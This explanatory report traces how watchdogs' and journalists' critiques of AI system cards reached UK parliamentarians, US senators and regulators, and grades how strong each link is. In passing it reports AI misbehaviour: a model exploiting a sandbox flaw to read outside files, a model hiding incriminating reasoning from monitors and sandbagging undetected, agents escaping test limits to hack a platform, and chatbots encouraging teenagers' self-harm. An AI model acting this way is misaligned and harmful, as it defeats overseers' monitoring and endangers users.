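# How outside critiques of AI system cards have reached legislators and regulators

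## What is a system card, and how can an outsider's reading of it reach a lawmaker?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, the trained program underlying a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It reports what the model can do, how the developer tested it for safety, which risks the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. Some companies call it a model card. The developer writes its own card, and until recently no law required it to publish one. Campaigners, journalists and independent researchers read the cards closely, and since 2025 some of their complaints have appeared in letters from legislators, hearings, a complaint to an attorney general and debates over bills. It is often hard to tell whether the outside reading caused the official action, because officials also follow the news, hear from whistleblowers and react to accidents.

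### What a card contains

System cards have grown long. *System Card* (2026), from the American company Anthropic, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is dated 1 September and runs past 200 pages, a fair example of what the largest developers now publish. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and computer security, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

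The card has a four-page summary, then chapters on severe risks, hacking ability, how the model handles harmful requests, and how it behaves when it operates a computer by itself. A long chapter on alignment covers whether the model does what its makers and users intend and whether it deceives them. Another chapter covers the model's possible welfare. The main text ends with about forty pages of capability scores.

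The chapter on severe risks matters most to lawmakers, and it depends on a separate document called a safety framework. This is a developer's published plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability triggers. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In the system card, the company reports which of the framework's thresholds the new model has reached. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, admitted "some uncertainty" about this, and released Fable 5.1 with the same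 biological safeguards as the model before it.

A reader who has both documents can check whether the test results support the rating and whether the safeguards match those the company promised for that rating. This takes patience but no special access.

An outsider reading a system card is limited to what the company chose to write down. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, examined the model too, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings agree with its own rating of the risk from automated AI research. Companies do disclose awkward findings, though. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed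 environment for testing, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

Cards also change after publication, so critics have to note which version they are criticizing. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 two days after release, partly because several figures named the wrong model. OpenAI revised a set of medical scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nearly three weeks after publishing it, because it had found a misconfiguration in the original run.

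### The promises behind the cards

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The administration, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called them "an important first step" and said that they took effect immediately. One commitment, as quoted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". It covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a Fortune article, quote what the reports were to include: safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Eight more companies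 joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

On the day the White House announced the agreements, the Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

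In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies from several countries, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Under paragraph VII, the companies promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share what they could not publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they promised to explain what part outsiders had played, "if at all", in assessing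 the risks of their models. Those outsiders could be governments, academics, campaign groups or members of the public.

Because paragraph VIII includes the phrase "if at all," a company that let no government test its model can admit it and still keep the promise. The company breaks the promise if it gives no explanation, so paragraph VIII is unusually easy for an outsider to check. Paragraph VII is much harder to hold a company to in an argument, because the company itself decides what counts as disproportionate.

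Neither set of commitments specified how many days after a release a report was due, or included a penalty for signatories that broke them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, accused Google of a violation in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, but acknowledged that the Seoul promises were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". For about two years, checking compliance was therefore left to anyone who chose to do it.

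California ended the purely voluntary period with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one, and a system card with the required information qualifies. The legislature wrote in its findings that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, submit a comparable document called a Model Report to the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models. Companies don't have to publish the full report, so outsiders there still depend mostly on system cards.

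### Who reads the cards, and what they object to

Some of the readers are watchdogs, meaning people or groups outside both the companies and government who compare what developers publish with what they promised. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, does this as its main work, and PauseAI does it as part of a campaign. Journalists read cards on release day. Other readers are independent commentators and researchers. For example, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the Seoul text paragraph by paragraph and notes which companies already complied, but leaves paragraphs V and VI unassessed as "too meta to evaluate".

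Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, begins his coverage of each major model with its system card, but even he skips parts. The card for Fable 5 had 319 pages, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he tells readers that past a certain length one has to skip things. In the later *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concentrates on what had changed since the previous card. This kind of reading could easily miss a problem that stays the same from one card to the next.

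Critics commonly make five complaints. The most direct is that a company released a model with no card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A similar complaint is that the card came late. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, weeks after releasing it to the public. That was too late for outsiders to raise concerns before launch.

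Critics also object to thin detail, especially about outside testing. When Google did publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the card first left out external tests and then, according to PauseAI, added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them. Without names, readers cannot ask the testers how long they had the model or what they thought of it. Critics of Meta's report on Llama 4 complained more generally that it was too short.

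A fourth complaint is that the safeguards in the card do not match the company's own framework. The Midas Project made this complaint in 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and OpenAI rejected it. Such disputes depend on the exact wording of the framework. They are the ones with legal consequences in California, where a large developer must now comply with the framework it has published.

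Finally, critics object when the headline is more comforting than the findings. In a recent case, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. The system card has evidence for the second claim. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also reports that Astra has become harder to monitor. It controls its written reasoning better than the older model and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to underperform, it could do so undetected. The drop in flags is less reassuring if Astra is also better at avoiding detection.

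Journalists focused on the contrast. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* described the details in the safety disclosures as more consequential, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) put "better at hiding" in its headline. OpenAI did put both findings in the same short overview at the top of the card, and the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. The mismatch is between the card and the advertising, and many officials will see only the advertising unless somebody shows them the card.

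### From reader to official

The most direct way to bring a critique to lawmakers is to draft a letter for them. A campaign group sets out the complaint and asks legislators to sign it. A journalist's article is a less direct route, in which a legislator's staff read it and ask the company about the issues it raises. Sometimes the article already includes a call for lawmakers to act. Nolan and Kahn quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, arguing that if companies kept falling short, lawmakers would have to "develop and enforce clear transparency requirements".

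Critics can also testify before legislative committees, which usually accept written evidence as well. In SB 53, the California legislature cites testimony from its own hearings and an expert report commissioned by the governor as reflecting the advances in AI that the law was meant to address. A group that thinks a company has broken the law can file a complaint with the responsible authority. Groups can also comment on a bill or, in California, sponsor one, which means proposing the idea to a legislator and campaigning for it.

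The effect of a complaint depends heavily on who receives it. *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that individual members of the US Congress can only ask for voluntary cooperation, while committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Nearly every House committee chair can issue one alone, but most Senate chairs first need the consent of the committee's senior member from the other party. A company can therefore ignore a senator's letter about a system card, though it risks some bad publicity, which the letter may be intended to create.

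A letter from a British member of parliament has no more force, and no regulator backs it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the government body that tests advanced models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute "is not a regulator", that its work has relied on voluntary cooperation, and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

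Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant report, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that spots a breach while reading a system card can send its analysis to the attorney general but cannot bring the case itself.

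There may be another opening at the federal level. One commentator, Brinsa (2026), forecasts in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence.

The AI Office has the strongest tools on paper. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. They allow it to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the law's *Article 91*, published by the European Commission, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the provider "shall supply the information requested".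 A scientific panel that advises the Commission can prompt such a request if it substantiates its reasons, which gives some outside experts a formal route that campaigners lack. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, doubts that the office has enough staff to use these powers and describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small.

### Grading the evidence

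The cases in Britain, the United States, California and the EU fall into three grades, according to how far the public record supports a link between a critique and an official's action. An official acting some weeks after a critic complains does not show that the complaint led to the action, though campaign groups have an obvious interest in saying it did.

A case has a *documented link* when the official text or the officials themselves cite the outside critique or repeat a specific finding traceable to it. It has a *probable link* when officials make the same specific complaint soon after the critics did but name no source. It has *no shown link* when the official action fits the critique but the record shows another cause that is enough to explain it, such as an incident or a whistleblower.

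In an invented example, a company called Larkspur releases a model on 2 March with a system card, which reports that an outside laboratory checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. On 9 March a watchdog points out that, according to two dates deep in the card, the laboratory had tested an earlier version. On 30 March a senator writes to Larkspur.

If the senator cites the watchdog's post in a footnote, the link is documented. If the senator cites nobody but repeats something that could only have come from the post, such as a mistake, that is about as good as a footnote. For example, the watchdog might miscount and write that 47 days separated the test from the release, when the true figure was 37, and the senator might then also write 47.

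Now suppose the letter has no footnote or telltale number, and the senator only asks why the laboratory tested an earlier version. The link to the critique is probable because the senator is raising the same specific complaint three weeks later. It is not documented, because a member of the senator's staff might have read the card and noticed the two dates unaided.

In another version of the story, criminals use Larkspur's model to break into a hospital's computers on 20 March, and ten days later the senator asks the company, in general terms, how it tests for safety. The watchdog's complaint could have prompted that letter, but the break-in is enough to explain it. The grade is therefore "no shown link", even if someone in the senator's office had read the watchdog's post. Staff rarely publish what they read, so the grades probably understate the influence of critics who work through private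 conversations. The grades also don't measure whether a letter has any effect, since Larkspur can ignore the letter even in the version with the footnote.

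## How did Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro report become a letter from UK parliamentarians?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. On 29 August, 63 parliamentarians from across the United Kingdom signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. The link between the two events is easy to trace because a campaign group compiled a dossier from journalists' questions and based the letter on it. The letter's influence on what Parliament and the government did next is much harder to trace.

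### Five weeks in spring

Google called the release "experimental" but said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". According to PauseAI's timeline, anyone could use the model for free from the first day. TIME, whose reporter Harry Booth later broke the story of the letter, dates the rollout to all of Google's free users a little later. By both accounts, everyone had access by 3 April.

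When Nolan and Kahn asked about the missing report, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied on 2 April that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer their question about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had examined the model, a noticeable omission because Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental, and that Google had already run safety tests. Fortune published its article on 9 April, which PauseAI wrongly gives as the date of Google's reply.

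The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a "preview" version that PauseAI considers essentially the same model. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. The next day Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston, the digital-rights adviser who had criticised the missing card, calling the document "meager". Bankston suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, but said it might instead have finished and now be holding back results until a model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller safety report "once per model family".

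On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. According to TIME, the new version included results for specific evaluations and concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Google published more technical reports up to June, and PauseAI found no names in those either, nor any statement about governments.

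By the summer, the complaint that Google had published nothing was out of date. That left narrower questions about who had tested the model, when, and whether the British government was among the testers.

### The dossier and the signatures

PauseAI set out the case in a short dossier, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Most entries in its timeline link to a news article or to the card itself, including archived copies from 17 April and 2 May. An MP's assistant could compare the two copies and see that the line about outside testers had been added between those dates. PauseAI said openly that it wanted to hold Google to account partly to "facilitate the passage of future AI regulation".

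In its dossier, PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment, because the model card came late and at first left out external testing. It argues that Google "explicitly" broke paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders, because the company would not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

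PauseAI called a protest for 30 June, and its volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign a letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) follows the dossier closely. The signatories call the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They remind Hassabis that he has said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, may arrive within five years. They argue that because Google helped to establish the Seoul standards, other companies will take its conduct as permission to ignore them. The signatories also write that the card appeared "a month later", which is slightly unfair to Google because the gap was a little over three weeks.

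They ask Google for three things:

- a definition of "deployment" under which a publicly accessible model counts as deployed
- a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on all future models
- for every release, the names of the government agencies and independent testers involved, and the exact timing of their tests.

TIME and Fortune reported 60 signatories, but the letter's page lists 63, perhaps because three people signed after the press received its copy. These "UK lawmakers" include 14 members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats, and 22 members of the House of Lords, two of them bishops. The other 27 sit outside Westminster, with ten in the Scottish Parliament, seven in the Welsh Senedd and ten in the Northern Ireland Assembly. The signatories came from more than ten parties. The best-known included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron,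 who campaigns on digital rights.

The press also got the date of the Seoul summit wrong. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both place it in February 2024, but the government published the commitments on 21 May 2024. Fortune's own April article had the right month. TIME had the letter first, so Fortune probably took the date from TIME.

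Every stage between the outside critique and the letter is documented. The signatories refer to Google's silence when "directly questioned by journalists", which is Fortune's finding, and the letter's page points readers to the dossier. This was easy to document because PauseAI UK wrote both the critique and the letter, and the parliamentarians only had to agree. Their agreement is real support, but it takes a legislator less effort than drafting a letter or asking a committee to look into the matter.

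### Does an "experimental" model count as deployed?

According to Doshi, Google gives an experimental version a limited release, collects feedback, improves the model and publishes the card when the production version launches. This approach has some merit, since a company that changes a model every few weeks could argue that a long report on each trial version would be outdated almost immediately.

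But the trial was not limited. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users, and it wrote on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". Labelling the model "experimental" does not change the help it gives someone trying to break into a computer network. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that invites the public to report back when the brakes fail. The signatories' reading of "deployed" is much more convincing than Google's.

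Even if that point is correct, it does not prove a breach. In paragraph I the companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They did not promise to publish the results by release day, and Google says it tested the model first. In an online discussion of the letter, one sceptic made this objection and added that a release-day deadline would push companies to rush their evaluations. Another participant replied that people naturally understand a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful. If Google had wanted two extra months, it could have asked for them when it signed.

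The case against Google is stronger under paragraph VIII, which does not depend on the word "deployed". Google could have met it by admitting that no government had seen the model. A generous reader might accept the mention of unnamed external testers as a partial explanation, but Google had explained nothing about the involvement of governments.

### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson responded by telling TIME and Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that UK AISI and other outside testers helped check Google's models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". PauseAI UK's page for the letter records no reply from Hassabis or the company.

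Google gave TIME more detail, naming three of the outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and confirming that UK AISI had received the model. It said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

The statement is misleading without the date. Fortune printed the sentence about checks "including by UK AISI" without it, so a reader of that article alone would reasonably conclude that the British government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release.

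Some critics therefore thought the letter had understated the breach. The signatories had accused Google of refusing to say whether the institute took part, but these critics thought it was worse that the institute did not have the model when hundreds of millions of people already did. One of them argued that the institute exists in large part to test models before release, and that if it had no early access, probably no other outside tester did. The claim about other testers is a guess, since Google did not say when the three named firms received the model. The words "as appropriate" in paragraph I also give Google some leeway. Still, the sceptic who had doubted the letter conceded that, on balance, Google had not fully complied.

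Google made the admission to TIME while the magazine was reporting on the letter, so the signatories could hardly have included it. Fortune had asked Google much the same question in April and got no answer. Of everything that followed the letter, this disclosure is the most clearly connected to it.

Google later moved towards what the signatories had asked for, at least on naming testers. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) was naming Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode on its website as outside testers of its models, including the new Gemini 3. A question in Parliament in January 2026, reprinted on the Parallel Parliament page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also refers to Google giving UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release. The letter may have helped, but the link is unproven, and Google may simply have returned to its usual practice, since it had worked with the institute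 on earlier Gemini models. The statements printed in TIME and Fortune contain nothing on the definition of deployment or the timeline for reports.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group picked Google because it was nearby, as DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had done as badly or worse. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025.

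### Questions to ministers

Some MPs had taken up the complaint before the letter came out. On 24 June 2025, one asked whether the science secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments, and on 2 July an MP asked what assessment he had made of Google's compliance "in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). A companion question the same day asked how the government would make all the signatories honour their promises (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

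These questions are probably linked to the critics, because they raise the same specific complaint and came during the weeks when PauseAI was campaigning on it. They name no source, so an MP might have got the idea from Fortune and never heard from PauseAI. Even then, an outsider's reading of Google's publications would have reached Parliament.

Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave the same answer to both questions about Google, including the same typing error. She said that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements", that UK AISI had "ongoing discussions" with developers, and that ministers welcomed Google's latest safety framework. The MP who had asked for an assessment did not get one, although UK AISI, which is part of the department Clark was answering for, must have known that Google had not supplied the model before release. The public learned this from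 TIME more than seven weeks later.

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google had given for Gemini 3. Google's admission to TIME had also raised the issue of access before release, but the MP mentioned only Gemini 3 as the reason for asking, so the link is probable at best. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", for commercial and security reasons. Under that policy, Parliament has to rely mainly on the companies to learn which models the institute saw early, which is what the signatories had complained about.

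Meanwhile, ministers were backing away from a law. In 2024, Peter Kyle, who later became science secretary, campaigned on a promise to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME. In July 2025, when an MP asked about compulsory testing before release, Clark still said the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. By October, Narayan was describing the institute's testing as "voluntary collaboration", in an answer reprinted by Parallel Parliament. By May 2026, he was telling the Commons that the government would ensure "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. That approach puts the duties mainly on whoever uses an AI system in a hospital or a bank, and does little about a developer's late safety report.

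According to Westminster Brief, a peer complained in the Lords in early 2026 that leading companies had "repeatedly made safety pledges they have then failed to keep" and asked when regulation would come. The complaint may echo the letter, but it is too general to trace to any one critic.

### The committees and the prime minister

The most prominent parliamentary call for a law came on 14 September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), asked the government for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Two of the committee's twelve members, Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed the letter to Hassabis, and the committee had questioned Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights.

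Even so, no link between the letter and the committee's report has been shown. The committee launched its inquiry in July 2025, before the letter existed, and cited other concerns, namely sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and developers who pass legal liability on to their customers. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, which is reason enough for a report. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both AI developers and those who deploy their systems.

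The same week, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, had proposed the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government rejected it as the wrong approach. This letter had more signatures than the one to Hassabis and went to someone with the power to legislate, but it did not address what a company had left out of a report.

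Other committees acted in response to accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough "in light of this incident" (House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Critics of Google had been asking nearly the same question for a year, but Onwurah gives the incident as her reason for writing, so the letter doesn't show that their criticism prompted it.

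The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closest to the substance of the Gemini dispute. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) suggested asking at the hearing whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing. In its November report, the committee warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and it listed pre-release safety evidence and independent checks on companies' safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a good example of all three problems. However, the committee attributed the damage to public trust to a run of recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, and it opened its inquiry with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Again, no link to the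 letter has been shown.

That committee has since pressed another company. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about an outside report by METR on how fast AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had cut parts of the published version. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne gave the company until 4 December to hand over the full text or justify each cut. Byrne names METR's report, so in this case the link between outside evaluators and an official's demand is documented. His demand also carried more weight than the letter to Hassabis, because he chairs a committee with an open inquiry and set a deadline.

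In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering, among other things, risk disclosure and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles settled before any dedicated British bill. His stated worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, and no link has been shown between his position and the complaint about Google's late card.

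## What have US senators asked developers about their system cards?

US senators have sent AI developers two rounds of letters about safety and disclosure. In July 2024, five senators questioned OpenAI because its employees had complained to journalists, but they did not mention system cards. In December 2025, four senators wrote to eight companies and listed specific faults in the companies' system cards, though the senators' main concern was chatbots that had harmed children. Both rounds were broader than the British letter to Google. The same four senators introduced a bill in September 2026.

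### Staff accounts of rushed testing

On 22 July 2024 Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their letter opens by citing "recent reports" about the company's "safety and employment practices". A footnote lists these reports, which are five articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Vox on subjects including resignations from the safety team, a whistleblowers' complaint to the financial regulator and a hacker's break-in. No system card appears in any footnote of the copy that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published.

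The senators' twelve questions follow the articles closely. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, whether it would stop enforcing contracts that barred former employees from criticising it, and how it kept foreign adversaries from stealing its models. In question 7 they asked whether independent experts could test systems before release. The senators never named GPT-4o, but the footnote to that question cites a *Post* article of 12 July in which employees described hurried safety tests of the model, which OpenAI had released in May.

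Three of the questions were loosely related to published reports. In question 10 the senators asked OpenAI to share what it had learned from monitoring its models after release, and in question 11 they asked whether it would publish "retrospective impact assessments" of models already in use. In question 12 they asked for documents on how OpenAI planned to keep its promises to the Biden White House, which included publishing a report on each major new model. They could have asked specifically about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier without a system card. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

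Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, nearly two weeks before the deadline. According to a syndicated report on the Indian news site NDTV, Kwon said the company would keep its promise on computing power "over multiple years". He said OpenAI would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, and he pointed to a new safety committee that was reviewing the company's processes. Altman added on X that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute on early access to its next model, a subject the senators had raised in question 9.

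Former employees could check OpenAI's answer about contracts against their own paperwork, but outsiders had no way to verify its answer about computing power. The senators had cited, in a footnote, a Fortune article reporting that OpenAI never fulfilled its promise on computing power.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman on 8 August, the day the GPT-4o card came out. Their letter, which Senator Warren's office (2024) published, deals mainly with whistleblower protection and Altman's private investments. Like the five senators, they relied on press reports of insiders' statements. They quoted Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI, where he helped lead long-term safety work, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and a former employee who called the company's safety work "rushed and not very solid".

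Kwon had told the five senators about an anonymous hotline for safety concerns, so Warren and Trahan also asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. In question 4, they asked whether OpenAI had changed its testing procedures after the employee's warning about GPT-4o and Microsoft's admission that it had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. They requested an account of every time a product had bypassed the safety rules and a flowchart showing who could veto a release. They also asked whether the US AI Safety Institute would be able to delay a release.

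The senators reminded Altman that he had told the Senate in 2023 that companies must follow safety requirements, including "publication of evaluation results". But their question about GPT-4o was about OpenAI's internal procedure, not the missing report.

Both 2024 letters are graded as having no shown link to anyone's reading of a system card, because the staff accounts in the footnotes are enough to explain them. Staff can tell lawmakers things that a card is unlikely to contain. Outsiders could learn from the GPT-4o card what the testers found, but not whether a launch date had cut their work short. But a question about a published document is harder to dodge, since both sides have the text. A company asked about its procedures can simply describe more procedures, which is partly what Kwon did in describing a hotline and a committee.

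### The December 2025 letters

Schatz wrote again in December 2025, this time with fellow Democrat Chris Coons and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. They wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika. Britt's office announced the letters on 16 December in *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025).

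The senators probably sent the letters on Thursday 11 December. A reformatted copy of NBC News's exclusive report, titled *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, survives on a site called NBC News Clone and gives the day as "Thursday". The reporter also mentions comments from the companies, which suggests that they had the letters before the senators' offices announced them.

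The letter's leading concern was harm to children from chatbots. In the copy addressed to Altman, which appears in Senator Schatz's office's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, the senators begin with users' wellbeing and describe chatbots that had "engaged in suicidal fantasies with children", drafted suicide notes and given instructions for self-harm. They add that even chatbots built for children, with extra safeguards, had produced violent and sexual content and material that encouraged eating disorders. The choice of recipients fits this concern, since it includes Character.AI and Luka, which make chatbots for role play and companionship and are not leading developers of general-purpose models.

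The subject was urgent because families had blamed teenagers' suicides partly on chatbots. A Florida mother was suing Character.AI, which denied her allegations. In October the company had said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Britt had recently joined another Republican, Josh Hawley, in introducing a bill to protect minors from chatbots.

Before asking about system cards, the senators argued that if companies struggle to prevent "relatively well-understood risks", there is reason to doubt that they can manage more complex ones. They then raised hacking and biological weapons, and asked companies to keep the promises they had made in Seoul or under a code of conduct from the G7, the group of large industrial democracies.

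The argument is only partly convincing. Different teams usually run the tests for biological weapons and for how a chatbot talks to an unhappy teenager, so failure at one does not prove failure at the other. But it is a fair reason to want published evidence on both. The senators did not accuse any company of breaking the Seoul commitments, although PauseAI and the British parliamentarians had accused Google of doing so less than four months earlier.

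The letter ends with numbered questions, which the web text omits, and a deadline of 8 January 2026. According to NBC News Clone, the senators asked for 11 commitments, including to study the long-term psychological effects of chatbots, to disclose whether companies use chatbot conversations to target advertising, and to work with outside experts on safety evaluations. The senators' summary adds a commitment to "timely, consistent disclosures" when companies release models.

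Anthropic and Meta initially referred the reporter to their transparency websites, although the complaint was that what companies publish is inadequate. Microsoft declined to comment. Character.AI said it was reviewing the letter and looked forward to discussing it. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Luka did not immediately respond. None of the eight companies appears to have published a formal answer to the senators. The four senators had no committee subpoena, so the companies did not have to answer.

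### Where did the complaints about cards come from?

The senators call system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison is generous, because developers choose what to put in their cards, while the law fixes the contents of a food label. The senators' five complaints are largely about this difference. The table lists each complaint with the closest earlier criticism and a grade for the link between them.

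| Complaint in the letter | Closest earlier criticism | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cards may not come out with the product | Fortune and PauseAI on Gemini 2.5 Pro and similar cases | Probable link |
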